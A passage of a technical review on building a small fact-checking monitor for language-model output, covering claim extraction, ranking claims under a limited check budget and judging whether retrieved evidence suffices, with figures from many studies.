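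A small monitor can use a small trained model, rather than a large one, to split sentences into claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples from a 405-billion-parameter one. They then rewarded it for claims that met a quality checklist and helped a 7-billion-parameter verifier reach the right verdict. Averaged over six test settings, F1 was 71.8 with this splitter, 71.1 with the large model and 69.2 with the small model before training. When they rewarded only the verifier's success, the splitter produced fewer, coarser claims and did worse on a dataset unlike its training data.

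Magomere and colleagues' results also show the danger of splitting too little. On long Copilot answers, they compared their trained splitter with Lu and colleagues' controller, which produced fewer than two pieces per answer on average. The system with the controller recognised only 8 percent of the answers that contained unsupported claims. The system with the trained splitter, which produced about 31 claims per answer, recognised 50 percent but also rejected 39 percent of the sound answers. The systems may have differed in more than their splitting, since Magomere and colleagues kept the controller's original configuration.

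A monitor that can make five checks may need smaller units for choosing a claim than for checking it. Splitting sentences into small claims helps it choose because a doubtful date is listed separately from the sound statements around it. The verifier could then receive the chosen claim with its full sentence and evidence retrieved for that claim. This would avoid checking a claim without its context or against evidence that wasn't retrieved for it, but none of these studies tried it on a live monitor.

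### Types of loss and their repairs

A limit on the number of claims can leave some out. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* allows at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer. The ten-claim limit would omit at least 30 claims from the 40-claim report, so a monitor should apply such a limit to each sentence separately. An extractor can also remove an error by correcting it. If the generator writes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1998, the extractor may write 1989, and the verifier will approve a claim that the generator never made. To prevent this, the same paper has the extractor copy claims exactly, even implausible ones. Exact copying conflicts somewhat with rewriting each claim to stand alone.

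Claims can also lose their context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", it could be judged false because Smith opposes regulation in healthcare. To measure how often this matters, they compared the verdict on each extracted claim with the verdict on a version that included all the relevant context. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5 to 13 percent of claims, depending on the extraction method. Claimify did slightly better than the other methods.

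Liu and colleagues fix this by attaching the context to the fact as labelled *qualifiers*. From a sentence about France's population, TriQua extracts the figure of 64.5 million and attaches the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. The verifier sees the fact and its qualifiers together but can report which piece is wrong. On long answers about varied topics, a model judged that 98.5 percent of TriQua's facts followed from the text, compared with 92.9 percent for a method that reduces every fact to a subject, a relation and an object.

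A claim extractor must either guess what an ambiguous sentence means or leave it out. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that both companies made both advances, or that each made one. If the context does not settle the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, so the monitor never receives the parts that are clear. *Molecular Facts* proposes resolving unclear names, but Metropolitansky and Larson object that its method relies on the model's own knowledge and may introduce errors. The risk is probably greater for a small model, which knows less. A live monitor can also hold the sentence back and try again when more text has arrived.

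Implied claims are harder to recover. "The city doubled its water charges, and three months later the mill closed" suggests a cause without stating one. Splitting it yields two true claims, and even a perfect check of both would not test whether the charges caused the closure. *SoK* treats misleading but true statements as a limit of the methods it surveys. Akhter and colleagues describe an earlier dataset that includes implied questions, but its creators derived them partly from journalists' finished fact-checks, which a monitor does not have.

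Relations between claims can disappear even when the extractor keeps every claim. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds a test for this from accurate summaries of books and television episodes, which a model rewrites so that the individual claims remain correct but the story as a whole is false. One fix is to record the relations before splitting. Magomere and colleagues have their splitter first list causes, time order, comparisons and negations, then write claims that preserve them. *TRUST Agents* (2026) stores the claims with a logical formula that specifies, for example, whether all of them must be true or only one, and adds links between causes and effects.

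Another repair is to return to the full claim after checking its parts. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, first tried a rigid method that splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence on each. They tested it with three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. Splitting lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve model-dataset combinations, by as much as 27.6 percentage points. They then had the model go back to the evidence, check whether any passage supported or contradicted the whole claim, and revise its verdict. This *re-scoring* recovered 53.2 percent of the lost accuracy across the ten combinations.

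In the worst case, accuracy had fallen from 88.7 to 61.1 percent, and re-scoring brought it back to 78.7. Splitting the same claims into atomic facts gave 93.3 percent, so the rigid categories seem to have caused most of the loss. Re-scoring still had one advantage over leaving the claims whole, since the cited passage established the claim in 59.3 percent of approvals rather than 49.7 percent. For a monitor, re-scoring would require more processing but no new search.

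Re-scoring cannot restore what extraction missed. Dey and Collomosse found that the errors left after their repairs increasingly involved the wrong person or property, because the extractor had never selected the passage needed to identify the right one. In the mill example, re-scoring could recover the "because" only if the monitor had kept the original sentence.

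## Ranking claims by importance, doubt and the chance of settling them

The monitor can choose claims from its list at random. This needs no extra model and gives every claim the same chance of being checked, however confident it sounds. A ranking rule is worth using only if it catches more than the 12.5 percent of errors that random choice catches on average in the 40-claim report.

Most rules rank claims either by how much they matter or by how likely they are to be wrong. Few account for whether a check could settle the question, even though a search that finds nothing useful uses just as much of the budget.

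### Ranking by importance

Newsrooms rank claims by check-worthiness. Amatya, V and Setty (2026) give models a typical set of criteria in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*. High-stakes claims about society as a whole, backed by numbers or studies, come first, followed by broad claims about policy and then local claims that mix numbers with opinions. Isolated incidents and hearsay score low, and personal stories score lower. Opinions, predictions and slogans are not worth checking.

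These criteria come from political fact-checking and only partly suit a monitor. They would exclude a wrong setting in a software manual because it matters only to the person following the manual. They also don't account for how likely a claim is to be wrong. A generator may nearly always get the national unemployment rate right but invent the title of the report it cites for it. A monitor that ranks claims by importance alone would check the rate instead of the title.

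Check-worthy claims appear even when users haven't asked for facts. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT, excluding mathematics and programming. Only a third of the users' messages openly asked for information, but check-worthy claims also appeared in stories and edited texts. When one user asked for a fake lawsuit, ChatGPT based it on an Ontario "Torture Act" that does not exist.

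Estimates of how common check-worthy claims are depend heavily on how they are counted. By a deliberately cautious estimate, at least 18 percent of the conversations contain one with the first extraction method and at least 51 percent with the second. Automatic labelling gives estimates as high as 76 percent. To test the labels, two of the researchers independently judged 200 claims. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for claims from the first method and 0.58 for claims from the second. People outside the project might well agree less.

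The models' labels varied more. Joko and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the same claims under two sets of instructions from earlier research. It marked 69 percent of the first extraction method's claims as check-worthy under one set and 34 percent under the other. Depending on the extraction method and instructions, answers averaging 219 words contained an average of 1.4 to 10.9 check-worthy claims. Five checks per answer would usually cover all of them at the lowest count but fewer than half at the highest. A developer who reports that a monitor "checks the important claims" therefore needs to specify whose definition of importance it uses.

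### How well small models judge importance

Amatya and colleagues wanted a cheap model for a commercial fact-checking service, so they compared small models with two large ones. The main test used 2,740 sentences from the 2016 US presidential debates. Human annotators had marked 26.5 percent of them as check-worthy. Using six examples, the models scored each sentence from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off.

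The researchers then corrected the scores using 1,314 labelled sentences from the 2012 debates. For each new sentence, the method finds the labelled sentences closest in meaning and subtracts the model's average error on them from the new score. If a model gives a sentence 0.8 but scored similar sentences 0.7 too high on average, the corrected score is 0.1.

The table shows F1 averaged over both labels, weighted by how common each label is. The corrections use the ten closest sentences. The middle column shows the results of averaging those ten sentences' labels without using the model's score.

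| Model | Model alone | Similar sentences' labels alone | Model with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.846 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.832 | 0.706 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.568 | 0.707 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.638 | 0.699 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.114 | 0.703 | 0.721 |

Without correction, the small models were poor at identifying check-worthy sentences, mainly because they marked too many. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma marked 65.7 percent of the sentences as check-worthy. A monitor that marked the same share of a 40-claim report would label 26 claims as important and still have to choose 5 of them.

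The correction helped a great deal, but most of the improvement came from the human labels. For the smallest Gemma, the labels alone gave 0.703, and adding the model raised this only to 0.721. A developer who has no labelled examples from the right field cannot expect the same gain. The correction also made some scores worse. The annotators had marked "I have no loans from Russia" as check-worthy, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma gave it 0.30, already too low. The correction, using three similar sentences, lowered the score to −0.33.

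F1 also doesn't quite match a monitor's task. It measures how well a model sorts all the sentences into two groups, but a monitor that can make only five checks has to rank the right five claims at the top.

### Ranking by the generator's doubt

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If it is about to write a year and spreads the probability over several years, it may be guessing. But a word can also have a low probability for reasons that don't make the text less accurate. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the model may be undecided about which fact to mention next or which synonym to use. Their measure, *Claim Conditioned Probability*, removes both effects, leaving only the doubt about the fact itself.

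Suppose that a generator has written "She studied" and goes on with "painting". It gave "painting" a probability of 0.40, "art" 0.20, "sculpture" 0.10, and "in", as in "in Paris", 0.30. A small language model compares the alternatives with the word that the generator chose. It treats "art" as having the same meaning and "sculpture" as a contradiction, while "in" would begin a different kind of claim and drops out. The score for the word is

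probability of the same meaning ÷ probability of the same kind of claim = (0.40 + 0.20) ÷ (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.86.

The raw probability of 0.40 would have made this look like a guess. If the generator had instead given "sculpture" 0.30, "acting" 0.20 and "in" 0.10, the score would be 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44, and the low score would reflect real doubt. The claim's score is the product of the scores of all its content words, and its doubt is one minus that score.

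Fadeeva and colleagues tested the measure on biographies of famous people, using FActScore to label each claim as supported or unsupported. They report the chance that the measure assigns more doubt to a random unsupported claim than to a random supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was between 0.66 and 0.71 for three generators with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but only 0.58 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Raw word probabilities gave 0.59 to 0.64 for the smaller generators and 0.54 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The measure adds only 3 to 8 percent to the running time, not counting the time to extract the claims.

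If the doubt scores of supported and unsupported claims follow bell curves of equal width, checking the five most doubtful claims in the 40-claim report would catch about 27 percent of the errors at 0.66 and 19 percent at 0.58. Checking five claims at random would catch 12.5 percent on average, so both are improvements, but the checks would still miss most of the errors.

The rule favours claims about which the generator was uncertain, so it misses false claims that the generator learned as facts. Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may be false and that the generator has no information about events after its training. The rule also needs the generator's probabilities, which a separate monitor may not receive. OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per word, which may partly explain the weak result for GPT-3.5-turbo. A monitor could compute probabilities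 with its own model instead, but Fadeeva and colleagues object that a second model might have generated something entirely different. A low probability from the second model would then reveal little about the generator's uncertainty.

They also found that every measure they tried became less accurate as they included more of the text. They suspect models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones. If so, a monitor that uses its five checks on the first five doubtful claims will be checking where errors are rarest. Saving every check for the end would also be a mistake, since early errors can lead to others.

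### Ranking by the monitor's doubt

The monitor can also use its own confidence to decide which claims need a search. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checker that does this while extracting claims. The extractor labels each claim "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant", "likely supported", "likely non-supported" or "unsure". If the label is one of the first three and the model gave it a high enough probability, the system accepts the label without a search. Otherwise it searches the web and reads whole pages.

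FaStfact settled an average of 58 to 78 percent of the claims this way, depending on which model had written the text. In the 40-claim report, that would leave 9 to 17 claims to search for, so a monitor with five searches would still have to rank them. Skipping searches and extracting claims from longer passages reduced FaStfact's token use to about 5,600 per text, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE.

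The monitor may share the generator's mistake, or be fooled by it, and skip the search. Wan and colleagues compared their system with human annotators on five sets of questions, using a score that rises with the share of supported claims and falls if the system lists too many or too few claims. The system's score was lower than the humans' on four sets. On the fifth, biographies, it was higher (0.677 against 0.522), so the system was too generous on the set where the annotators found by far the most unsupported claims. These scores include claims that the system did search for, so the skipped searches may not be the cause.

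A small monitor has less knowledge than the model that Wan and colleagues used. If its confidence reflects this gap, it will search more often and save less; otherwise, it will approve more errors from memory.

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, try to catch false confidence by measuring consistency as well as certainty. *Certainty* is usually the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false". For *consistency*, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false, and another model measures how strongly the explanations contradict each other. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the right answer will mention Canberra under either assumption, while one that hasn't may argue for whichever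 assumption it is given.

The two signals give four ways to handle a claim:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | Give the verdict without searching | Search for the disputed point |
| **Uncertain** | Work out which fact is missing and search for it | Search repeatedly until the evidence is enough |

Claims in the top right cell matter most, because a model that is certain but contradicts itself may be wrong. On all three test sets, searching for the disputed point gave better verdicts on these claims than a longer general search, with F1 rising from 0.55 to 0.67 on one set.

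The method seems to help some weaker models a lot. On one set of claims about general knowledge, GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 on false claims was 0.23 with FIRE, a system that searches when the model's reported confidence is low, and 0.66 with both signals. The much stronger GPT-4.1 improved only from 0.65 to 0.68. But the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained just 0.03 on two test sets and lost 0.04 on the third, so a large gain is not guaranteed with a small monitor.

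The combined signal is also still a rough guide. With GPT-4o-mini on one test set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 percentage points, down from 39. A model that is certain and consistent but wrong will still skip the search. Writing several explanations for each claim also takes time that a live monitor might better spend on a search.

### The value of one check

Importance and doubt each leave out something that the other includes, and both leave out whether a check would work. A simple formula combines them:

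value of a check = chance that the claim is unsupported × harm if it is × chance that the check settles it ÷ cost of the check.

Suppose a report contains three claims that take the same effort to check. Claim A gives the year a small company was founded. The generator often gets such dates wrong, but they are easy to look up and seldom matter. Claim B gives the maximum safe dose of a medicine. The generator is probably right about it, but an error could injure someone. Claim C describes what two directors agreed in private. It is as likely to be wrong as right, and there is probably nothing about it on the web.

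| Claim | Chance unsupported | Harm | Chance of settling | Doubt × harm | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: founding year | 0.30 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| B: maximum dose | 0.05 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.00 | **0.80** |
| C: private agreement | 0.50 | 5 | 0.1 | **2.50** | 0.25 |

A monitor that ranks claims by doubt alone, or by doubt multiplied by harm, checks C first, but that search settles nothing nine times out of ten. The full formula puts B first and C last. Ranking last doesn't make C safe to publish, but the monitor can mark it as unverified without searching.

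The third factor should be the chance that a check exposes the claim if it is wrong. A search can often confirm a true claim but fail to expose a false one, since few web pages mention that a meeting never took place. The monitor can estimate harm in any unit, as long as it uses the same scale for every claim.

Small errors in the estimates can change the ranking. B ranks first because its estimated chance of error is 5 percent. If a convincing sentence leads the monitor to lower that estimate to 1 percent, B's value falls from 0.80 to 0.16, below both other claims. B falls behind A at any estimate below 3.4 percent. Few models can tell a 3 percent chance of error from a 5 percent one, so a developer might set a minimum estimate, such as 5 percent, for any claim that could cause serious harm.

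A live monitor has to decide whether to check each claim before later claims appear. It can check any claim whose value exceeds a cut-off, set at a level that about 5 in 40 claims exceeded in earlier reports. Halfway through the report, the monitor can lower the cut-off if it has used few of its checks, or raise it if it has used most of them.

The idea of choosing checks for their power to change the result predates chatbots. *Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking* (2019) deals with claims that rest on many database values, some of which may be wrong, when a checker can look up only some of the true values. In one experiment, a rule that picked the values most likely to overturn the claim had a better than 98 percent chance of finding a counterargument using 7 percent of the budget. A simpler rule needed 74 percent. Those experiments had explicit probabilities for the possible values,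 but a monitor reading prose would have to guess them.

### A ranking that did worse than chance

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar formula on whole answers waiting for human review. The formula replaces the chance that a check settles the claim with the chance that a reviewer can repair the answer from the available evidence. The test used 360 wrong answers and 360 matching correct ones, made from public questions about finance and science. Some wrong answers had an altered number or a reversed direction, such as a rise that should be a fall. Others had an unsupported addition, an exaggerated scope or a conclusion that did not fit the evidence.

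With time to review 5 percent of the answers, or 36 of them, the rankings gave these results, averaged over 32 runs and converted here from percentages:

| Ranking | Wrong answers found | Of these, repairable |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 8 |
| Chance of being wrong | 36 | 4 |
| Known errors, most severe first | 36 | 0 |
| Chance of being wrong × repairability × severity | 36 | 35 |

Ranking by risk found twice as many wrong answers as random choice, but only half as many that a reviewer could repair. At a budget of 10 percent, it still led to fewer repairs than random choice, about 14 against 16. At 20 percent it led to more, about 43 against 32, while the full formula reached 102. A detector that is very good at finding errors can therefore still use up a small budget on errors the reviewer can't repair.

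The size of the effect depends heavily on how Park and colleagues designed the test. They assigned severity and repairability by type of error, and a fixed rule treated wrong conclusions, the most severe type, as impossible to repair. That rule produced the zero in the third row. The full formula's advantage at the 20 percent budget also depended on the ratings, and it disappeared when the researchers raised the ratings behind repairability by 0.2.

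But at the 20 percent budget, the formula left out every answer with an exaggerated scope when choosing what to review, and the errors that remained were more severe overall than those that remained when answers were ranked by risk. That would be a poor result for a monitor that only has to warn the reader, since a warning about an exaggerated claim is useful even if nobody can supply the exact correction. The monitor should therefore estimate whether a check can expose an error, and consider later whether the error can be fixed.

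### How much a cheap screen can add

All these rankings use a cheap signal to decide where an expensive check should go. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on what such a signal can achieve. If a system screens *K* items and can verify *B* of them, then

share of useful checks ≤ *p* + 0.59 × √(*J* × *K* ÷ *B*).

Here *p* is the share of checks that would be useful if items were chosen at random, and *J* is how many bits of information the screen gives about whether an item is worth verifying. In the 40-claim report, a check is useful if it lands on an unsupported claim, so *p* is 0.05, and *K* ÷ *B* is 8.

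A screen that provides only 0.01 bits of information per claim could raise the average number of errors found with five checks from 0.25, the average for random choice, to at most 1.08. With a quarter of that information, the limit is 0.67, which is about half the possible gain. Even a weak screen can therefore be worth having, though each further improvement adds less.

The limit is loose. Under the bell-curve assumption, a doubt score with a result of 0.66 provides roughly 0.01 bits per claim, but five checks guided by it would find only about 0.54 errors on average.

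When the budget covers only a small share of the claims, the screen's average quality matters less than which claims it ranks highest. Screening many more claims helps very little if the scores follow a bell curve, but it helps much more if the screen occasionally gives an item an extremely high score. A detector for invented citations might do this, because a reference that appears in no catalogue is almost certainly an error. Lei You assumes that the items are independent and that nobody is trying to deceive the screen. A generator trained to get past the screen would break the second assumption.

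### Confident errors

Every ranking that uses doubt puts an error at the bottom of the list if the generator writes it fluently and the monitor rates it as plausible.

Suppose the two errors in the 40-claim report are the founding year, with a harm of 2, and the maximum dose, with a harm of 20. The generator guessed the year, so the year ranks among the five most doubtful claims. It learned the wrong dose from its training data and wrote it with high confidence, so the dose ranks thirtieth. Checking the five most doubtful claims catches the year but misses the dose. This catches four times as many errors as checking five random claims does on average, but it prevents less harm. It prevents a harm of 2 per report, while random choice prevents an average of 12.5 percent of 22, or 2.75.

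It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The doubt scores of Fadeeva and colleagues were weakest for the strongest generators. On Arabic biographies by GPT-4, Claim Conditioned Probability scored 0.56, and two simpler measures scored 0.50 and 0.48, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4 making few errors, which also makes the figures uncertain. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.23 on false claims, which suggests that a weaker model's stated confidence is a poor reason to skip a search. Park and colleagues found a ranking that did worse than chance because it chose errors that were hard to repair, not because it missed confident ones. None of these experiments included the test that would settle the question, which is to sort errors by both confidence and harm and then compare a ranking with random choice.

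Adding harm to the ranking partly solves the problem, because it can move the claim about the dose into the top five even though doubt about it is low. This fails when the monitor does not identify a claim as dangerous.

As another precaution, the monitor can choose some claims to check at random. If it uses four of its five checks on the top-ranked claims and picks the fifth at random from the other 36, it has a 1 in 36 chance of checking the dose. That hardly protects the reader of any one report, but over 100 reports with one such error each, the random checks would reach about three of the errors, and the developer would learn that the ranking misses errors of this kind. Random checks also give a fair estimate of how many errors remain among the claims that the ranking passes over, and they may make it harder for a generator to learn which claims usually go unchecked. However, each random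 check leaves one fewer for the claims that seem most worth checking.

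## Judging whether the evidence is enough

After picking a claim and searching for evidence, the monitor must judge how well the handful of passages it found support the claim. Suppose the report on the Norfield paper mill also includes the sentence, "The mill laid off 140 workers in the spring of 2017." The monitor finds an undated local newspaper article about layoffs at the mill after its largest customer cut orders. The article confirms the layoffs but neither the number nor the time. The monitor would have found the same article even if the generator had guessed both details, so it can't use the article to tell whether they are correct.

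### The third verdict

Fact-checking systems usually choose among three verdicts. A claim is *supported* if the evidence shows it is true and *refuted* if the evidence shows it is false. Otherwise the verdict is *not enough evidence*, which is the right one for the layoffs. This verdict depends on the passages as well as the claim, so a better search can change it.

Some systems add a fourth verdict, which *AVeriTeC* (2023), a widely used collection of 4,568 real-world claims, calls *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*. One of its claims is that the United States reduced its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4 percent in 2018. A monitor that found only the comparison between 2007 and 2017 would approve the claim.

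A monitor's most harmful mistake is to treat weak evidence as enough to support a claim. Approving a false claim is worse than leaving it unchecked, because the reader sees it marked as approved and no later check is likely to catch the error. Withholding a verdict on a correct claim wastes a check and leaves the claim unsettled, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

Evidence can also be sufficient without being true. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if it gives a plausible, definite answer, even a wrong one. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. This definition lets a model judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, as a monitor must. The monitor must still consider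 separately whether the source is reliable.

### Removing parts of the evidence

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues ran the first experiment on what evidence fact-checking models accept as enough. They began with claims that three language models of the time (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) all judged correctly from complete evidence. They deleted a sentence or a grammatically optional phrase from the evidence and asked human annotators whether the rest still settled the claim. One claim was that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. With "heavily" deleted, the evidence shows only that he revised it.

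When a deletion left too little evidence to judge the claim, the models detected a missing date 63 percent of the time but a missing adverbial modifier, such as "heavily", only 21 percent of the time. This may be because a passage that has lost one adverb still shares nearly all its words with the claim.

The models were much more reliable when they judged the evidence insufficient than when they judged it sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues collected 1,000 cases in which all three models considered the trimmed evidence enough, and the annotators disagreed in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases, all three models considered it not enough, and the annotators agreed in 972. The 43 percent disagreement rate in the first group doesn't measure how often the models would be wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers removed something from all the evidence and chose how many cases of each kind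 to include.

The models wrongly accepted trimmed evidence as sufficient more often when a sentence was missing than when a phrase was. In one dataset, each claim required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Of 200 cases from this dataset where all three models accepted evidence with a sentence removed, the evidence was insufficient in 156. It was insufficient in 55 of 200 such cases with a phrase removed. Training on trimmed evidence raised BERT's F1 on the sufficiency test for this dataset from 58 to 75, and the extra training examples needed no human labels.

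These models are now very old, but later ones have shown a similar weakness. Joren and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions accompanied by retrieved text. The models did well when the text was sufficient, but when it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often declined or answered wrongly even with sufficient text. The large models declined less often when they had any retrieved text at all. Gemini declined every question without it and 18.6 percent with it, while Claude's rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent. Some of this drop is welcome, because the text often contained the answer.

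Models also answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of the cases with insufficient text, partly from memory and partly by luck. A monitor that does the same makes an error even when the claim is true, because it reports that the source supports the claim when the source does not.

One remedy is to ask separately whether the evidence is enough. Joren and colleagues tested this on 115 difficult examples, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly 93 percent of the time and a 24-billion-parameter model did so 88 percent of the time. They also combined the smaller model's answer with the main model's own confidence and had the main model decline to answer when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10 percent.

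In a harsher test within their study of 300 claims with fixed evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced each claim's evidence with passages written for other claims on similar topics. The 9-billion-parameter model still gave 43 firm verdicts, of which 27 were correct, and the 27-billion-parameter model gave 21, of which 17 were correct. This suggests that the models were partly relying on memory, although some of the passages may have been relevant.

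Requiring a quotation did not prevent such verdicts. The researchers also tried a procedure in which the 9-billion-parameter model plays several roles, and every verdict needs a quotation that one of the roles has approved. The model still gave verdicts on 38 claims. One was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The model judged this claim refuted, quoting a genuine passage about a prank website called React 365 that had only the number in common with the claim.

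The larger model was more cautious here, but Joren and colleagues found that large models answered too readily. So size alone does not reliably predict whether a model will withhold a verdict when it should.

### Test scores and how to read them

The second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition, tested fact-checking systems under conditions close to a monitor's. Each system had to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that the best of seven systems scored 0.33 out of 1. No system scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The systems averaged 0.03 and 0.02 on these two classes, compared with 0.28 on refuted claims and 0.22 on supported ones.

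These scores are lower than plain accuracy would be, because a correct verdict counts only if the system also retrieved adequate evidence. Teams had little reason to predict the two uncertain verdicts, which were the right answer for only 5.9 percent of the claims, and some left them out. The incentives for a monitor are different, so a system tuned for this competition would make a poor monitor without changes.

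A smaller human evaluation avoids part of the scoring problem. Readers looked at 198 samples of the evidence the systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. When readers found the evidence insufficient, the systems had answered "refuted" in 41 percent of cases, "supported" in 30 percent and "not enough evidence" in only 24 percent.

High scores on cases with insufficient evidence can also be misleading, because they depend on how the researchers built the cases. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) compares several ways to build them. The easiest replaces the evidence with a fixed placeholder meaning that there is none. A harder one supplies a passage on the same subject that does not settle the claim.

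Three small models trained with placeholders scored an F1 of 1.000 on other placeholder cases and 0.000 on the harder ones, because they had learned to recognise the placeholder. On 54 hard cases that human annotators had checked, one of these models never withheld its verdict, and most of its errors were false approvals. When trained with passages on unrelated subjects instead, the model did only slightly better, withholding its verdict in 22 percent of the hard cases and wrongly approving the claim in 57 percent.

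Fine-tuning can also damage a model that starts out well. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters recognised 96 percent of the 54 hard cases before fine-tuning, partly because it overused the verdict "not enough information". After fine-tuning with placeholders alone, it recognised about 1 percent. Fine-tuning with a mixture of easy and hard cases left it at 86 percent and made it better at telling the three verdicts apart. The test has just 54 cases, all about scientific claims, so it can establish only large differences like these.

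Building hard cases takes care because a passage that looks insufficient may in fact settle the claim. Annotators who reviewed 250 candidate cases rejected 10.8 percent because the evidence supported or refuted the claim, or because the case was ambiguous or otherwise invalid. Qiu and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a score on insufficient-evidence cases state how the cases were made, give separate results for each kind, and report how often the system wrongly approves or refutes a claim. A monitor's developer can build realistic cases by saving related but inconclusive passages from the monitor's own searches.

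### What small verifiers do well

Small models are good at checking a claim against a supplied document. The best version of *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters and roughly matched GPT-4's accuracy at this task. *ThinknCheck* writes a short explanation before its verdict. Both decide only whether the document supports the claim, so they give the same answer when the document refutes it and when there is not enough evidence. That answer is enough to prevent a false approval, but the monitor cannot use it to decide whether to correct the claim or keep searching.

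Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can give all three verdicts, though they differ greatly in caution. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) tested three of them on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. For each claim, a search program picked five sentences from a source document. The second column of the table combines claims the source contradicts with claims it does not settle, and its percentages come from the study's counts.

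| Verifier | Supported claims approved | Other claims wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, if a second checker agrees | 49% | 2% |

Suppose the monitor checks claims that have a 30 percent chance of being wrong, like the founding year in the earlier example. At these rates, a claim approved by Mistral would still have a 9 or 10 percent chance of being wrong, and one approved by Qwen about 2 percent. But Qwen leaves more than a third of the correct claims unapproved.

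The last row shows that more caution does not always help. The second checker was a smaller model that judged the five sentences one at a time, and the system withheld its verdict whenever the two disagreed. This rule corrected 11 of Qwen's mistakes but overturned 133 of its correct verdicts, because the second checker was too weak. On its own, it was 37 percent accurate, compared with 81 percent for Qwen.

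Much of that weakness came from how the system combined the probabilities for each sentence. It compared the probabilities of support and contradiction but ignored the probability that the sentence was neutral, meaning that it neither supported nor contradicted the claim. For one claim, 97 percent of the total probability was neutral. Support had slightly more than half of the remaining 3 percent, so the system labeled the claim "supported". It labeled 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence as either supported or contradicted. A developer who combines scores from several passages should include the neutral probability in the calculation.

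Small models can also run a full investigation. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system built on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. It plans its queries, searches the live web, summarises each article, combines the summaries and searches again if it finds a gap. It reached 76.4 percent accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, using only pages published before each claim. A version with 32 billion parameters did no better on a sample of 100 claims.

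The 4-billion-parameter model scored 76.4 percent overall with searches and 52.0 percent with no evidence, so the searches helped. However, a system that always answered "refuted" would score 61 percent, because that is the share of claims that are refuted. The two uncertain verdicts apply to only 14.6 percent of the claims, so a system that never used them could still score up to 85.4 percent. The model's overall accuracy therefore does not show that it can recognise when the evidence is not enough.

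ClaimCheck is also too slow to run alongside a generator. It takes 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre processor, while the generator in the running example writes all 40 claims in 10 seconds. The model's step-by-step reasoning accounts for only about 5 of the 66 seconds, and it is worth keeping because accuracy on a sample of 100 claims fell from 75 to 54 percent without it.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

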